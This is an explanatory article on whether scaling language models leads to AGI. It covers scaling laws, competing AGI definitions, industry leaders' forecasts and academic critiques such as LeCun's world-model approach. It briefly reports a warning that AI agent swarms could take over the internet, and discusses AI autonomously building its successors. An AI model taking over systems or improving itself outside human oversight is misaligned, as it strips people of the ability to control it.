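# The disagreement between AI company leaders and academic researchers over whether scaling language models will lead to AGI

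## What the two sides disagree about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work, though there is no agreed test for it. Several heads of AI companies expect such systems within a few years and think the methods behind today's chatbots will be largely enough to build them. Many academic researchers doubt that those methods are enough. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes a typical statement from each side. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said that the milestone "could come as early as 2026". Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who was then also chief AI scientist at Meta, said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", meaning the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

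Amodei's and LeCun's claims do not strictly contradict each other. Amodei gave a date and LeCun ruled out a method, so both could be right if somebody finds a better method in time. The labels "company" and "academic" do not fit neatly either. LeCun spent 12 years at Meta and then left to found AMI, a start-up building a different kind of AI, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. The real disagreement is easier to see with some knowledge of how people build language models and what they mean by scaling them.

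### How a language model is built

Engineers make a large language model (LLM) in stages, and they can spend more computing power on any of them.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. Software splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a stretch of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares that output with the token that actually came next, and slightly changes the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers, often many billions of them) so that the right token would have received a higher probability. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct next token is already in the text.

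A pretrained model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant, so companies train it further, partly on examples of good answers and partly with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and the training program shifts the parameters towards the attempts that scored well. The scores can come from a person, another model, or a plain program that runs the model's code or checks its final number. This matters for the dispute because pretraining rewards a model for matching what people wrote, while reinforcement learning rewards it for succeeding, even if the successful attempt doesn't resemble anything in the training text.

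Developers can also use more computing power after training, while the model is answering, which is called test-time compute. The model may write pages of reasoning before answering, or make a hundred attempts and keep the best. Its parameters stay fixed. Developers also connect models to tools. The model writes a search query or a few lines of code, surrounding software runs it, and the result is added to the model's input as text. The industry uses the term "agent" for a model that runs this loop for a long time on one job.

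### Scaling laws

Much of the companies' confidence goes back to scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error in pretraining to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of very different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. They found that the error followed smooth power laws, meaning that each doubling of an input cut the error by the same fraction. Doubling the parameters, for instance, cut it by about 5%. Whether the network was deep or wide hardly mattered. Amodei, then at OpenAI, was a co-author.

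Kaplan and colleagues also advised that developers with ten times the computing power should make their model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Laboratories followed this advice by building very large models and training most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow at the same rate. They traced much of the difference to the way Kaplan and colleagues had trained their models. Engineers gradually shrink the size of each adjustment during training, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run, which made training on less data look less effective than it is. To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.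 It did better on a large range of tasks than Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters that was trained with the same computing power.

Their formula for the error is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text.
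- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A and α are fitted constants that set how much error comes from the model's limited size. B and β do the same for the limited amount of training.

Hoffmann and colleagues reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, and 70 billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,868, so the size term is 406.4/4,868, or 0.083. The same calculation gives 0.163 for the data term. Adding both terms to E gives a predicted loss of 1.94.

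Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. If computing power increases tenfold and the increase is split evenly, N and D each grow by a factor of the square root of ten, about 3.16. That gives 221 billion parameters, 4.4 trillion tokens, and a predicted loss of 1.86.

The published constants need correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the coloured dots in a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly with those constants. One cause was that β had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28. The other, which Hoffmann's team confirmed, was that the fitting program had stopped too early. The table shows the example with both sets of constants. Small mismatches in the sums come from rounding.

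| Constants | Parameters and tokens | E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 221 billion, 4.4 trillion | 1.690 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.865 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 221 billion, 4.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |

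Ten times the computing power lowers the predicted loss by only 3.7 per cent on the published constants and 2.7 per cent on the corrected ones. On the published constants, the probability the model typically assigns to the correct token rises from about 14.4 to 15.5 per cent. Most of the loss is E, which no amount of training can remove, but the removable part falls by 29 per cent on the published constants and 34 per cent on the corrected ones. Kaplan and colleagues thought this removable part was the more meaningful measure, and that even a small reduction in it might greatly improve quality. Enthusiasts and sceptics can both cite this calculation honestly, and both would agree that the returns diminish, because another tenfold increase would remove roughly the same share of a smaller remainder.

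*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives step by step that an even split is efficient because α and β are nearly equal. The corrected constants put the best ratio near 20 training tokens per parameter. Developers now often deliberately ignore that ratio. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it minimises training loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for what the model costs to run. A smaller model trained on far more text is cheaper to use, which matters a lot when each answer involves long reasoning.

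It is unclear how far the formula can be trusted beyond the runs it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that it describes Hoffmann's own data well, but that a version fitted to small runs predicts larger ones less accurately as the gap in computing power widens. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that there is also no settled explanation of why the loss follows a power law. Kaplan and colleagues said the same in 2020, and added that without a theory it is hard to know when to rely on such laws.

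The larger gap is between loss and intelligence. No term in the formula stands for reasoning, planning or competence at a job. L is an average over every token of ordinary text, most of it routine, while the step that determines whether a proof works may take up a dozen tokens. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would mean better performance on the tasks people care about. Chinchilla provides some evidence that it does. It scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. Still, researchers cannot predict from a loss figure which abilities will appear, or when.

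The disagreement comes partly from how people score the tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and RAND researchers checked, cites work by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo on abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Many of these jumps disappear under a finer-grained score. Suppose an answer needs ten correct tokens in a row and there is no partial credit. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 80 to 90 to 95 per cent, the pass rate rises from 11 to 35 to 60 per cent. Steady progress in prediction can therefore look like a sudden new skill. This fits the companies' view that gains are dependable, but it does not show that the gains will ever cover everything a person can do.

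### Narrow and broad scaling

The laws above describe only pretraining. Narrow scaling means adding parameters, data and computing power to pretraining without changing the method. Broad scaling means adding computing power to any part of the present approach, including reinforcement learning and reasoning at the time of use. Broad scaling includes narrow scaling, so anyone who thinks narrow scaling is enough to reach AGI must think the same of broad scaling. But a person can consistently reject narrow scaling as a route to AGI while accepting broad scaling.

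LeCun rejects both kinds of scaling as a route to human-level AI, though his phrase "just scaling up LLMs" could refer to either. In late November 2026 he argued that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report. That statement rules out one kind of narrow scaling but leaves room for a model that also learns from video or from practice at tasks. His wider view leaves much less room. In Seoul the month before, he had said that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world, not from LLMs (IT之家, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026).

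Francesca Rossi of IBM, a past president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, does not fit clearly on either side. Brodsky reports in *Beyond big models* that Rossi doubts bigger models will be enough, and that she proposes adding a symbolic component, a program that follows explicit rules of logic, to check whether a language model's answers make sense. Developers already do something close to this when they train a model against a program that checks its proofs, or give a finished model a proof checker as a tool. Someone could therefore accept both Rossi's doubt about size and her remedy, and still expect the present approach, broadly understood, to reach AGI. Rossi herself probably would not go that far, because she also thinks models must "truly understand, not just predict", and a checker added at the end may not meet that requirement.

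The defenders mostly defend broad scaling. Sarma and colleagues include synthetic data, tool use, written-out reasoning and incremental changes to the architecture in their case that scaling is enough. This makes the position more plausible but harder to refute. If every improvement counts as scaling, no result could show that scaling had fallen short, so the claim needs a limit on what counts. A larger budget for reinforcement learning clearly counts, while LeCun's proposed alternative, which learns abstract representations by observation instead of predicting tokens, clearly does not. Reasonable people will differ on cases in between, such as a language model that keeps changing its own parameters while it works.

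### What would count as AGI

Definitions of AGI cause as much confusion as methods do. A system that proves hard theorems but cannot do housework might count as AGI under one definition and not under another. LeCun described a similar gap in his Seoul remarks. He granted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, but pointed out that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice.

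OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but it does not specify how to measure "most". A system that could only prove theorems would not qualify, because few people do that for a living. Whether a system that could do all desk work would qualify depends on the measure. Desk work might make up more than half of the total in a rich country when measured by wages, but it might well not when measured by hours worked worldwide. Unpaid housework may not count at all.

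Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI". His 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can do whatever a person working at a computer can do, and can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. It needs no body, though it can direct robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. A system that could only prove theorems would not meet this definition, but one that could do all kinds of desk work could meet it even if it could not do housework.

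Surveys of researchers generally ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which under the strictest definition means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An AI that could only prove theorems or do desk work would not qualify, because people are also paid to do physical tasks such as cleaning houses. An older definition requires only that machines can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Sarma and colleagues use the name HLMI for both versions, so a predicted date for HLMI means little unless the reader knows which definition the survey used.

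In the opening exchange, Amodei said powerful AI could come "as early as 2026", while LeCun was talking about human-level AI and stresses shortcomings in dealing with the physical world. A system could therefore meet Amodei's description and still be far from what LeCun means by human-level AI.

Even forecasters who share a definition of AGI may be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capable system first exists (probably inside the company that made it), when it is widely used, and when it later has a measurable effect on the economy. In their example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct.

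### Four separate claims

Behind the phrase "scaling will lead to AGI" there are four claims that people often accept or reject as a package:

- Scaling will continue to improve models.
- Scaling is sufficient for AGI.
- AGI is near.
- AGI is possible.

The claim that models will keep improving is the easiest to accept, and sceptics can accept it without conceding much. Sarma and colleagues separate whether the present trend will continue from whether it leads to general intelligence at all. A model's loss could keep falling towards the irreducible loss, E, for decades without the model ever gaining some ability that people have. Better scores are therefore direct evidence of improvement, but they support the claim that scaling is sufficient for AGI only to the extent that they show abilities sceptics had said were out of reach.

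Whether scaling is enough to reach AGI is a separate question from how soon AGI will arrive. Scaling might be enough but require far more data or computing power than anyone can supply soon. It might also fall short, with researchers finding the missing idea as early as next year. LeCun, who firmly rejects the idea that scaling language models will be enough, wrote in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", which is not very far from some of the companies' own estimates. He added that it could take much longer.

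In Amodei's account of how powerful AI will arrive, systems that are good at coding and research help to build their successors. If such a system invented a new architecture that reached AGI, both sides could claim to have been right about scaling. The sceptics' strongest reply comes from Sarma and colleagues, who write that current systems may also be unable to invent whatever would replace them, in which case people would have to supply the new idea.

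Hardly anyone in this dispute says AGI is impossible. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt, one of the academic critics Barfield quotes, comes closest. He thinks it will take computers "a long time, if ever" to match human intelligence.

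## What company leaders have predicted, and why

Besides Amodei, three company leaders have made well-known predictions about human-level AI. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Elon Musk's company xAI makes the Grok models. Jensen Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI companies train on. All four have said that such systems are very near or already here. Amodei has explained his reasons at the greatest length and Altman has added some important points, while Musk and Huang have mostly given dates.

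### Dario Amodei

Amodei's best-known forecast is more cautious than quotations of it suggest. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. He then set timing aside, because the essay was about the five to ten years after such a system exists. He thought powerful AI would probably resemble the language models of the time, but that it might need a different architecture, several interacting models or a different kind of training.

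Short quotations of his definition leave out that the computers used for training could afterwards run millions of copies of the model, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. That is why he calls it "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and expects such large effects from it.

Five months later, Anthropic restated the forecast with three different degrees of confidence. Responding to a White House request for advice on AI policy, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The introduction to the same document states that the technology "will be built during this Administration", which means by January 2029. On its website, Anthropic summarised the submission as "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It credited this expectation to Amodei's essay, although he had given 2026 only as the earliest possible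 date.

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be considerably further off, but that he saw "a decent chance" of its arriving within one to two years and "a very strong chance" within the next few. He gave no percentages. He was blunter that month at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that Amodei said AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two, and eliminate half of white-collar jobs within five. His essay makes a narrower claim about jobs, that AI would disrupt half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs over one to five years. It also says that the effects on society could trail the technology by a few years.

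Amodei came closest to saying that scaling is enough in June, when he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that powerful AI is the likely result if the scaling laws "continue for only a year or two longer". This prediction is still conditional, and he was also counting on AI systems to help build their successors.

By the autumn, Anthropic's CEO was talking less about when powerful AI would arrive and more about delaying it. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on September 12 he called for an immediate slowdown and warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. He told CBS News that the "exponential" pace was a warning sign. In a statement quoted by PBS News, he said a slowdown might provide "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability". He gave no date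 for those levels, but an extra year or two would hardly matter if he thought they were decades away.

### Sam Altman

Altman has publicly changed his mind about whether existing methods are enough. In November 2023 he told an audience at the Cambridge Union that language models could still improve a lot, but that reaching AGI would take another breakthrough. In January 2025 he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". He may well have changed his mind because of o1, a model that OpenAI released between the two statements and had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

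His February 2025 post, "Three Observations", contains the closest thing he has written to a theory of scaling. He described AGI loosely, as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields, and gave no date for it. His observations were these:

- A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly computing power and data.
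- The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months.
- The social and economic value of steadily rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

Altman concedes a lot by saying that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources. If each tenfold increase in resources adds one step of intelligence, a developer who has spent $1 billion on a model must spend $1 trillion to get three steps further. Altman's case therefore depends on his other two observations. Costs have to keep falling, and each step has to be worth enough for investors to pay for the next. The falling cost he cited was the price of using a model, which helps with the cost of training only indirectly.

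Altman has been more specific about automating research. In October 2025 he announced that OpenAI's goals were an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. TechSpot (2026) reports that he had predicted AGI by 2030. Kahn reports that by January 2026 he was saying AI had already begun to move past AGI towards superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than all humans combined. The two statements are consistent only if the meaning of AGI changed in between.

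OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters he thought OpenAI had reached AGI, but that readers could decide for themselves. The company's official account did not use the term, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Three days later, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay arguing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Altman reposted the essay and called it important.

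### Elon Musk and Jensen Huang

Musk uses a demanding definition of AGI and gives early dates for it. In an April 2024 interview with Nicolai Tangen, head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, he defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human and expected it in 2025 or within two years. In October 2025 he put the chance that xAI's next major model, Grok 5, would be AGI at 10 per cent and rising. At Davos in January 2026 he said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year and would be by the end of 2027. He expected it to be smarter than all of humanity together by about 2030 or 2031.

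When Musk talks about obstacles, he mostly talks about hardware. He told Tangen that a shortage of chips had held back training and that electricity would be the next constraint. At Davos he warned that the United States could soon make more chips than it can power. He probably thinks, then, that computing power is most of what is missing, but he did not argue for that view on either occasion.

Huang's definition of AGI has changed more than any other company leader's. At Stanford in March 2024, he said that AGI might be five years away if it meant passing every test people could set. In March 2026, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI was already here, this time defining it as the ability to create a $1 billion company, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. On September 6, he wrote on X, "AGI has arrived", and congratulated OpenAI on GPT-6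 Astra. The Next Web notes that he gave no definition. He stressed that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. He also wrote, "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*.

Huang's claim is hard to assess because he gave no criteria for testing it. By the standard he used in March, it has yet to be shown. Gil Luria, a technology analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, said that Astra could build a billion-dollar company in theory, but that this remained hypothetical until somebody did it. Other people use the stricter standard of matching a well-educated adult's versatility and proficiency. The AI critic Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks to make that standard concrete, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and mastering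 a new video game within hours. ARC Prize, which runs one of the reasoning tests that OpenAI highlighted at the launch, said it was not claiming AGI. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on that test with OpenAI's own supporting software and 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up.

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, also told Roytburg that AGI had "absolutely" not arrived. He had just asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded only after he supervised it for three hours. That is a fair complaint about AI in ordinary use, but it is little evidence about Huang's claim because Halperin wasn't using Astra.

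The table sets out the main forecasts in order of date.

| Speaker | Date of statement | Term used | Predicted date | Did the speaker say scaling alone would suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | April 2024 | AGI, as AI smarter than the smartest human | 2025, or within two years | No |
| Amodei | October 2024 | "Powerful AI" | As early as 2026, possibly much later | No; he allowed for new architectures and training |
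| Altman | February 2025 | AGI | None | No; he said that gains continue with spending |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | As soon as late 2026 or 2027 | No |
| Altman | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a goal) | No |
| Amodei | January 2026 | "Powerful AI" | As little as 1–2 years away | No; he also relied on AI doing AI research |
| Musk | January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | No |
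| Huang | March 2026 | AGI, as the ability to create a $1 billion company | Already here | No |
| Amodei | June 2026 | "Powerful AI" | Likely if scaling laws hold for a year or two more | Nearly |
| Huang | September 2026 | AGI, undefined | Already here | No, though he stressed the number of chips |

In these statements, the leaders expect the present approach, broadly understood, to provide most of what AGI requires, and that expectation needs an argument. They do not claim outright that scaling alone will produce AGI, so critics who attack that claim are attacking something simpler than what the leaders said.

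### The argument from continued trends

Company leaders start their argument with the past results of scaling. Some of the trends Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 held while the inputs grew more than ten-million-fold. Amodei, a co-author of that paper, now says the evidence covers more than a decade. He adds that AI's abilities kept rising smoothly even as people repeatedly announced that it was "hitting a wall".

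The claim that the trends have held so far is empirical, but Amodei has widened what he means by a scaling law. The 2020 paper covered only errors in predicting text. In January 2026 Amodei said the laws describe how, with more computing power and training tasks, systems get "predictably better at essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". In June he wrote that they predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities", and linked those words to the 2020 paper. The paper does not predict this, and its formulas describe diminishing returns, much as Altman's logarithm does.

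Amodei's "exponential" makes more sense as a claim about progress over time, for which there is separate evidence. In a footnote to the January essay, he cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 50 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person about four hours. METR calls this task length the model's time horizon. In March 2025, it estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months more recently.

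A rough extrapolation from these figures gives dates close to Amodei's "one to two years", with a strong chance in "the next few", although he does not derive his dates this way. Going from four hours to a 40-hour working week takes 3.3 doublings, which is about 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 23 months if it doubles every seven. Reaching a working month of 167 hours takes 5.4 doublings, or between 22 and 38 months.

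Any projection beyond the latest measurement is an extrapolation from past ones. A model that succeeds half the time on well-defined software tasks may still be far from doing a job, where the tasks are vaguer and failure can be expensive.

The leaders also point to the breadth of what models can do. Developers trained networks to predict text, and the same training produced the ability to translate, write poetry and answer tax questions, without a separate program for each. Amodei observes that models struggled with primary-school arithmetic three years before he wrote but had since begun to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and that they were improving at similar rates in biology, finance and physics. He concedes that their strengths and weaknesses differ from people's, but thinks they are advancing "fairly uniformly along every dimension", so the unevenness may not matter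 in the end.

Amodei somewhat exaggerates how low the starting point was. He wrote that three years earlier AI could barely write a single line of code, but in mid-2022 programmers were already paying for GitHub Copilot, which could suggest whole functions. The improvement since then is still enormous. It is well established that many abilities emerged from general training, but the claim that the remaining ones will emerge in the same way is a generalisation from past cases. Amodei's own phrase "able to measure" shows where this generalisation is weak, because abilities that are hard to test, such as good judgement over several years, could lag without anyone seeing it in the scores.

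Reinforcement learning strengthens the case for scaling because it gives developers something else to scale. A company that runs short of good text can still build more tasks for a model to practise on. This is why Amodei's later description of scaling includes "training tasks" as well as computing power. Altman counts the computing power used to run a model, as well as to train it, among the resources that raise intelligence. When OpenAI introduced o1, it reported that the model's results improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. Huang has reason to notice the same shift, because long reasoning uses a lot of chips. In Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of his March keynote, he emphasises reasoning, agents and the running of models.

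Models have improved with practice on tasks with clear scores, and company leaders predict that these gains will spread to the rest of human work. Sceptics doubt this because a computer can check a proof or run a program in moments, but nobody can quickly score a company strategy.

### AI that does AI research

The other parts of the argument assume that people will keep improving AI at about the present rate. Amodei thinks this is probably too cautious. He wrote in January 2026 that AI already writes much of Anthropic's code and so substantially speeds up work on the next generation of models. He thought the company might be only one or two years from having one generation of AI that "autonomously builds the next". Altman made a similar case in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", describing the help that researchers already get from AI as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement",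 an early form of AI that improves itself. He also pointed out how different progress would be if people could do a decade's research in a year.

The idea that AI could automate AI research also gives the leaders an answer to critics who say that language models lack something essential, such as the ability to learn continuously or plan well. Even if the critics are right, companies could use thousands of copies of a model to look for a solution, provided the model can do most of a researcher's work. AI research suits language models better than most jobs do, since much of it consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results. On this view, scaling can lead to AGI indirectly, by producing an AI researcher good enough to find whatever is missing.

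Anthropic appears to be planning on this basis. The company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. After a close reading of the filing, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that "closing the loop" of AI improving AI is the core of its business plan, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Amodei also wants to restrain the process. In a recent essay on pacing AI development, he offered that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless.

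There is some evidence for a loop in which AI builds better AI, but it is incomplete. AI writes much of the code. According to a group cited by ABC News in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly in November as the year before. Extra staff and computing power would also speed up development, however, so the doubling does not show how much AI contributed. The prediction that AI will build its successors without people is an extrapolation from this faster work, and so is the hope that such AI would find the missing ideas.

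The rest of the research process may also limit the gains from faster coding. Suppose that coding takes up 60 per cent of the time in a research project, and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole project then goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast, because people would still have to choose the experiments and wait for the results. Amodei himself notes that writing all the code is very different from doing a software engineer's whole job. Defenders of the loop can reply that AI will choose the experiments too, but large experiments would still need time and chips.

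Amodei used to give more weight to such limits. In a footnote to his 2024 essay, he wrote that powerful AI would probably help create even more powerful AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people might imagine because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. He was writing about the period after powerful AI exists, so this does not strictly contradict what he says now about progress towards it. But diminishing returns could apply to both periods, and he has not explained in his later essays why they should matter less before powerful AI arrives.

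Halperin raises a different doubt, based on financial markets. He argues that if investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, they would expect to be richer later and would demand higher interest rates to save now. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth should add about one point to real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Roytburg reports that Altman and Amodei have talked of growth of 5 or 10 per cent or more, which by Halperin's reckoning implies real rates near 10 per cent. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but remain far below that level. This is decent evidence that most investors do not share the leaders' expectations, but weaker evidence that the leaders are wrong, since investors may know less about what the next models can do.

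### Where the leaders disagree

The leaders disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. Huang says it has, and Brockman is inclined to agree. In June 2026, Amodei still put his "country of geniuses" a year or two of further scaling away. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since a system that could found one successful company might fall far short of Amodei's millions of fast, tireless Nobel Prize winners. Huang also attaches less importance to AGI than his announcements suggest. According to TechSpot, he has said it should not be the industry's true goal.

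The leaders disagree more sharply about what the forecasts imply. Huang followed his announcement by promising more chips. On the same day, Pachocki called for extreme caution and predicted that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Amodei wants the industry to slow down. He and Huang have also clashed over jobs. In June 2025, after Amodei warned of mass losses of entry-level office jobs, Huang told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said.

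Amodei and Altman differ most on method from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and thinks that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs. Amodei's 2024 essay also allowed for a new architecture, and Altman said in 2023 that a breakthrough was necessary. They now differ from Hassabis mainly in their confidence that today's systems, or the AI researchers built from them, can supply whatever is still missing within a few years.

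## Why academic skeptics say scaling is not enough

Company leaders expect language models to gain whatever abilities they still lack through more of the current kind of training, or through research done by the AI systems it produces. Four prominent critics doubt this, and each thinks something different is missing. Yann LeCun says the models lack a model of the physical world. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, says they lack a reliable grasp of abstract rules. François Chollet, a former Google engineer who designs reasoning tests, says they lack the ability to pick up new skills from little experience. Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, says they don't learn from the results of their own actions.

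### LeCun: intelligence needs a model of the world

LeCun's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To act intelligently, a system must predict what its actions will do and plan on that basis.
2. Text leaves out most of what a system would need to learn to predict the physical world.
3. Language models learn mainly from text, and they produce one token after another without first working out the consequences.
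4. Therefore, making language models larger will not bring them to human-level intelligence.

He doesn't deny that the models are useful, and told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that there is plainly a market for them. He says they succeed because language is easy. In Seoul in October, he said that predicting the next word works well for orderly sequences such as code and mathematics, but that most real-world information is far less predictable (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

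LeCun compares a chatbot with a small child to show how little text contains. In talks in 2024 and 2025, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes per second, which comes to 115 trillion bytes. A language model that trains on 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each, receives 90 trillion bytes. So a child takes in about as much data through the eyes in four years as a chatbot gets from a large part of the public internet. Dina reports that LeCun made a stronger claim in Paris in July, that a child learns more about the world by watching it than a chatbot learns from text.

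The calculation is a weak argument for that conclusion. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, while text is a condensed record of what people thought worth writing down, so the two can't be compared byte for byte. LeCun replies that repetition helps, since a network can only learn from regularities. But people who are blind from birth grow up as intelligent as anyone else without visual data. They do have touch, hearing and a body to move around in, so their case is compatible with a weaker version of LeCun's claim, that some contact with the physical world is necessary.

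### How joint embedding prediction works

LeCun set out his alternative in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. It centres on a world model, an internal representation of how an environment works that lets a system predict the results of its actions. He proposed training this model with what he calls a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

The design addresses a difficulty with predicting video. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because there are only about 100,000 of them, but a video has too many possible next frames to list. A network that has to produce a single best guess for each pixel tends to output a blurred average of the possible futures. It also uses much of its capacity on details such as the movement of leaves, which are unpredictable and rarely matter.

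A JEPA makes its prediction at a more abstract level:

1. One network, an encoder, turns the part of the video that the system can see into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. A similar encoder turns the hidden part, such as the next few seconds, into another embedding.
3. A third network, the predictor, takes the first embedding and tries to output the second. It may also receive an action, such as a movement of a robot's arm.
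4. The training program measures the distance between the predicted embedding and the real one, and adjusts the networks to reduce it.

Because the system never has to reproduce the pixels, the encoders can drop unpredictable details. This freedom creates a problem that next-word prediction doesn't have. If both encoders output the same numbers for every video, the prediction error falls to zero but the system has learned nothing. Designers have to prevent this collapse, for example by penalising embeddings that vary too little between videos.

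Once the predictor takes actions into account, the system can plan. It encodes a picture of the goal, runs many possible action sequences through the predictor, and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Brown University (2026) reports that LeCun said in an April lecture that a model that predicts the world after an action can be used "for planning". He also called the industry's reliance on language models to reach human-level intelligence "complete BS".

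The best-known test so far is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and colleagues at Meta published in June 2025. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* recommends it as a technical example of his approach. The researchers trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. In two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, robot arms using the model picked up and moved a cup in 80 per cent of attempts and a box in 65 per cent. The researchers had to supply pictures of the intermediate stages as well as the final goal.

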